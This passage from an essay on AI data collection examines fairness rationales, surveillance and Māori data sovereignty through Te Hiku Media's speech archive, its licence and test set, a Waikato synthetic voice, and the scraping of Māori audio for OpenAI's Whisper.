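If fairness had been a major reason for data capture, some collection might have slowed after that, but the evidence from policing points to expansion. In June 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported on a government document with plans to give local police the face-recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. Immigration enforcement was enough to justify expanding surveillance, without any appeal to fairness.

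This episode proves very little about the critics' claim. The app identifies people in the street, whereas the dispute over gap-filling is mostly about data for training and testing. Immigration policy changed in the same period, and could have increased surveillance more than losing the fairness rationale reduced it. The orders were directed at federal agencies, so companies that sell in Europe or in American states with their own rules still had reasons to test for bias. Datasets also take years to plan and collect.

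The strong version of the claim could also still be true, because fairness work could extend data capture even if other motives extend it more. A better test would compare companies that depend on federal contracts with companies that don't. Suppose that after the orders, the dependent companies halved their recruitment of people from under-represented groups, while the others cut theirs by a tenth. That would be some evidence that official support for fairness had been driving collection, but a researcher would still have to check whether the companies had stopped collecting such data or had only stopped describing it as fairness work.

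### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

Some communities have tried to keep control of data about them from the start, instead of waiting for a company or a government to share that control. A community's authority over how others collect, hold and use data about it is called data sovereignty. The best-documented example concerns te reo Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand. The state tried for a long period to replace it with English, and about 71,000 people speak it fluently.

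Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in New Zealand's far north, has recorded native Māori speakers since the 1990s. It wanted software to transcribe its archive, so it ran a campaign to collect enough speech to train a model. More than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and provided over 300 hours, according to *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a blog post by NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku uses. The volunteers were filling a gap in the data, but for an organisation that answers to their own community.

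Te Hiku holds the recordings under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which allows their use only for the benefit of Māori people. The Spinoff's *reclaiming the future* reports that contributors keep ownership and that the licence prohibits discrimination and surveillance. Outside partners must also accept the licence, according to the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. On paper, then, the community can refuse collection, set the purpose and license the data.

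Te Hiku has used its power to set the purpose of its test data. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, describes how Te Hiku built its own test set after examining FLEURS, a public test set in 102 languages. The Māori part of FLEURS had four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation, reading sentences that translators had adapted from Wikipedia. Te Hiku's set has 37 speakers. Its most important recordings are of four people born before 1930, because the community most wanted to preserve the sound of native speech.

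On Te Hiku's test set, the share of words its model got wrong fell from 27 to 10 per cent. As the model improved on older native speakers, it got worse on FLEURS, a public test, and slightly worse on some younger speakers. Te Hiku accepted this, but a company that relied on FLEURS would have treated the same change as a failure. Because the community controlled its own test, it could decide what counted as an error.

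### What control cost

Te Hiku had resources that many communities lack. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022), a set of slides from the organisation, lists a claim over radio spectrum for 4G phones as the source of funding for the speech research. The claim was made under the Treaty of Waitangi, an 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The New Zealand government later paid for work on the test set through a science fund. The work was slow because one person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert checked it.

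Te Hiku's control also limits outsiders, who can't easily check its figures because it withholds the test set to protect the community's sovereignty. A community can also have control without every member sharing it. Duncan and colleagues admit that the test set favours the speech of the far north and that men outnumber women among the speakers.

A smaller project at the University of Waikato kept even tighter control. Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice for one Māori dialect from less than eight hours of speech by Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher whom they paid. Sixty-eight fluent speakers told real recordings from synthetic ones 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), which reprints an article from IEEE Spectrum, reports that Google gave money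 for the work without conditions. A local company donated a year of hosting and computing power, after which the project will need another source.

Keegan has not released the voice and is discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three tribes, so someone who needs a screen reader in the dialect may have to wait. The discussions also expose an ambiguity in the checklist. Under ordinary intellectual property law the voice belongs to Katipa, but Keegan explains that in Māori terms it belongs to the collective. A rule giving each person full ownership of her data would let her sell something her relatives also regard as theirs.

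### Scraping anyway

Neither project could prevent others from building Māori systems without permission. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained on about 680,000 hours of audio from the web. About 1,400 hours were in Māori, more than three times as much as Te Hiku's first training set. In a post quoted in *8th February 2023* (Willison, 2023), Te Hiku's language project asked where the data came from and who had given OpenAI the right to use it.

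Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, said in RNZ's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that generative AI could help revive Indigenous languages, but he found it "concerning" that a non-Māori organisation had released a speech model in his language.

A licence can do little once a company has trained a model, as the response to one removal request shows. In *Māori language governance & removal*, posted on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how others could use their data, and retraining Whisper without the language. The person who replied pointed out that only OpenAI had the training data, so nobody else could retrain the model. He suggested a setting that would stop it from producing Māori text, but the model would still retain what it had learned from the recordings, and anyone who downloaded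 it could ignore the setting.

By 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity could all write fluent standard Māori. According to Telkom University, much of this ability came from text and audio that companies had scraped from Māori communities and scholars without permission. A Māori speaker who wants help with a letter benefits from it, and the companies had done well by the usual measure of inclusion, since their products worked for a group that earlier systems had served badly. But they had not shifted any power to Māori people, who could not refuse the collection, set its purpose or license the data.

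Te Hiku's licence binds only people who get data from Te Hiku, so it does not stop a company from scraping other recordings from the web. A community can withhold only what it has not already published. To stop the scraping, it would need a law or enough political pressure to make a company give in.

Organised refusal has sometimes shifted power away from governments. Dencik describes how Dutch campaign groups challenged SyRI, a data system the state used to administer welfare, and won because the court found that it infringed human rights. The campaigners did not have to show that SyRI made more mistakes about one group than another, and the government could not have answered the ruling simply by collecting more data to equalise its errors.
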